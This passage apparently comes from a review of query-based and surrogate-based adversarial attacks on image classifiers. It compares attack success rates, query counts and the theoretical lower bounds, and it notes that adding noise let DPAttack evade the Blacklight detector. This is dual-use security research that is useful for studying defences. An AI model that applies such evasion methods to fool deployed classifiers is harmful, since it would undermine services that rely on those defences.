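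The worst case in the theorem also requires a nearly ball-shaped region, whose border is about equally far away in almost every direction. On the ResNet-50 that Liu and colleagues used, the average ℓ2 distance to the border was 49.4 along Gaussian noise and 28.9 along DPAttack's starting direction. GeoDA, another label-only attack, treats the border as nearly flat. If the border is flat, an attacker who knows its orientation can go straight to the nearest error.

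None of this shows that an attack gets within a constant factor of the minimum distance, since comparing attacks can only show that some do not. After 10,000 queries, the Biased Boundary Attack's average distance was 4.7 times that of PARS-OPT with two surrogates, so it was at least 4.7 times the average minimum. PARS-OPT improved by only 7 percent over the last 2,000 queries, but this doesn't show that it was near the minimum, because it may have been stuck near an error that was not the closest.

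Finding the factor for the best attack would require a lower limit on the distance to the nearest error, such as a certified radius. A white-box attack gives only an upper limit. If the certified radius were 1.5, an attack that reached 3.05 would be within a factor of about two of the distance to the nearest error. Certified radii for ordinary networks of this size are usually far too small to be useful, so the factor remains unknown.

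### Surrogates and zero queries

RIBA, DPAttack and PARS-OPT attack one image at a time, whereas the attacker in Głuch and Urbanke's model needs one rule for all inputs. If she can use surrogate models alone to find a rule that reaches half the white-box error on at least 99 percent of training runs, the query complexity is zero.

Zimmer and Karame provide a way to test this. They trained ten surrogates with various architectures and looked for perturbations that fool all of them and keep working after small changes. They then applied the perturbations to other networks without any queries. For comparison, they ran the Square attack with 500 queries per image. Both attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The table shows the percentage of images that each target got wrong:

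| Target | No attack | Surrogates, no queries | Square attack, 500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, default training | 5% | 100% | 74% |
| CIFAR-10, learning rate 0.0001 | 17% | 52% | 87% |
| CIFAR-10, five networks trained on separate data | 22% | 31% | 70% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 14% | 31% | 32% |
| ImageNet, default training | 31% | 89% | 66% |

White-box error cannot exceed 100 percent, so any rule under which the target misclassifies at least half of the images meets the requirement. The surrogates met it easily for both networks with default training. The accuracy bound of Głuch and Urbanke does not cover these networks either, because the surrogates yield points within the budget that the trained network almost always misclassifies.

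It is unclear whether the surrogates reach half the white-box error on the adversarially trained network, because Zimmer and Karame do not report that error. The surrogates produce an error of 31 percent, which is enough if the white-box error is no more than 62 percent. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues tested in 2019 had an error of 53 percent under attack at the same budget. If the two networks are similar, the surrogates reach half. But almost half of the 31 percent consists of images that the network gets wrong even without an attack. Excluding those, the surrogates add 17 percentage points, slightly less than half of the roughly 40 that the white-box attack added on the 2019 network.

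The surrogates clearly failed against the combination of five networks, each trained on a separate fifth of the data with a learning rate of 0.001. The Square attack shows that the combination's white-box error is at least 70 percent, so the surrogates needed at least 35 percent but reached only 31. A low learning rate makes a network's gradients less similar to the surrogates'. It also makes the network less smooth, which Zimmer and Karame link to its weakness against query-based attacks.

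This failure does not prove that the attacker needs queries. The surrogates had default settings, while the attacker in the definition could copy the low learning rate and the division of the data. But the surrogates probably learned from the same CIFAR-10 images as the targets, which the definition does not allow. Zimmer and Karame also averaged only three training runs. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a rule works on 99 percent of runs would take 299 successes in a row.

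Surrogates also help attackers who do make queries. *Latent Danger Zone* (2025) uses them to train a generator of adversarial images. At an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, its attack fooled an ImageNet ResNet-50 every time, with an average of 3.3 queries. RayS, a label-only attack without surrogates, needed 244 and succeeded on 97.6 percent of images. But surrogates can make an attack worse when the attacker wants the network to output a particular class. In such targeted attacks on Inception-v4, the reduced version of ARS-OPT reached an average distance of 7.38 after 20,000 queries, compared with 8.33 when two surrogates were added.

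### A proof that an attack succeeds

Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, prove that their attack finds an adversarial example within a fixed number of rounds. This seems to contradict the lower bounds. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker queries the target on the image x and on the 299 images closest to it in a random pool of 10,000.
2. She trains a surrogate on the answers and uses its weights to find an adversarial example for it.
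3. She submits this example to the target and stops if it works.
4. If it fails, she adds it and the target's answer to the training data, narrows the search to a region around the failed point and returns to step 2.

The radius of the new region is t times the distance between her last two points, with t = 0.99 in the experiments. The proof makes three assumptions. The surrogate must fit every answer so far, with half the gap between its two highest scores always larger than some c. Its scores must never change by more than G times the ℓ∞ distance moved. Finally, step 2 must succeed in every round. The number of rounds is then at most about

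ln(Gρ/c) / ln(1/t),

where ρ is the budget.

In the proof, the attacker's points get closer together until two consecutive points are so close that the surrogate must give them the same label. This label is wrong, because the second point fools the surrogate. But the surrogate also matches the target's answer at the first point, so the target must have given the same wrong label there, which means the attack had already succeeded.

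If the target is right everywhere within the budget, the attack cannot succeed, so one of the assumptions must fail. If the surrogate keeps fitting the answers and its scores stay smooth, it eventually has no adversarial example left in the narrowed region, and step 2 fails. Step 2 can also fail if the target has an error that the attacker has not found, as with the hidden dip. The theorem is therefore compatible with the lower bounds, because its assumptions exclude the cases in which they apply. Chistyakova and Pautov describe the assumptions as practically verifiable, but the attacker learns whether step 2 succeeds only by running the attack. They leave weakening this assumption to future work.

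The guarantee also takes many rounds. At t = 0.99, every tenfold increase in Gρ/c adds 229 rounds. Most of the experiments allowed 500 queries, which leaves 200 after the first step. At one query per round, that is enough for values of Gρ/c up to about 7.5. But the program generates ten candidates per round, and if each uses a query, the remaining 200 allow only 20 rounds, enough for values up to about 1.2. Chistyakova and Pautov do not report G or c, so readers cannot tell whether the guarantee applied to any of their runs.

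The attack succeeded on all 100 images tested for each combination of two networks, two datasets and two types of access. With label access to an ImageNet ResNet-50, its average ℓ∞ distance was 0.153, compared with 0.180 for GeoDA and 0.361 for the ℓ∞ version of HopSkipJump. Those two attacks also succeeded on every image. The attack keeps looking for closer examples until its queries run out, so its average of 488 queries does not measure how quickly it first succeeds.

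The distance of 0.153 is larger than the stated budget of 0.125. The pixel scale may explain this, since the reported distance for the Square attack also exceeds its listed budget, by a factor of two. None of the targets was adversarially trained, so the experiments do not test the case where the crucial assumption is most likely to fail.

Chistyakova and Pautov want to help regulators prove that a model is not robust. An adversarial example proves this no matter how the attacker found it. A guarantee would be more useful when the attack finds nothing, but in that case step 2 may have failed.

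### The case for the bounds

Errors are rarer on adversarially trained networks, and attacks with limited queries often fail. A defender could argue that this makes these networks a better test than ordinary ones, because they look more like the classifiers in the proofs. But an attack can also fail because there is no error within the allowed perturbation. If the main difficulty were finding errors, white-box attacks would do much better than query-based attacks. SignHunter came within three percentage points of the best white-box attacks on two adversarially trained networks, and Krone and colleagues report that RIBA can match white-box attacks on another.

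A better argument is that even a small lower bound would be valuable for services that limit queries. If a service allowed 20 queries per customer and every attack needed at least 21, no customer acting alone could succeed. Suya and colleagues list rate limits, fees and the risk of raising suspicion as real constraints on attackers. Fu and colleagues add that defences that look for attacks in the query history force attackers to use fewer queries.

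No theorem guarantees that limiting queries will protect a deployed image network, and the measurements suggest that the limit would have to be very low. Liu and colleagues attacked four commercial image-labelling services with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. DPAttack succeeded on 75 to 100 percent of images, with medians of 21 to 23 queries. A version with a fixed setting succeeded on 67 to 91 percent, with medians of 6 to 22. A limit low enough to stop these attacks would also restrict ordinary customers, and it would not stop an attacker whose surrogate models already produce examples that fool the service.

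Detection has a similar weakness. Blacklight, a defence that looks for suspiciously similar queries, caught six competing attacks at least 95 percent of the time, on average within 11 queries. When Liu and colleagues added random noise to DPAttack's queries, Blacklight never detected the attack, which fooled the network on 43 percent of images within 100 queries. Some attackers can make unlimited queries. Suya and colleagues give the example of a model that runs on the attacker's own computer inside an encrypted enclave, which hides the model's weights.

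The bounds apply most directly to classifiers designed to be hard to search. But random partitions protect only against tiny perturbations, and planting secrets in a network does not hide its ordinary errors. Distorting the scores does not hinder label-only attacks, which now need only a few dozen queries to make a standard network give some wrong label.

By hiding the scores, a defender can still force an attacker who wants a particular wrong class to make many queries. When Xu and colleagues tested such attacks on Inception-v4, the best average ℓ2 distance after 2,000 label queries was 42.6, and it took 20,000 queries to reach 7.4. No lower bound shows that a better attack would also need this many queries.
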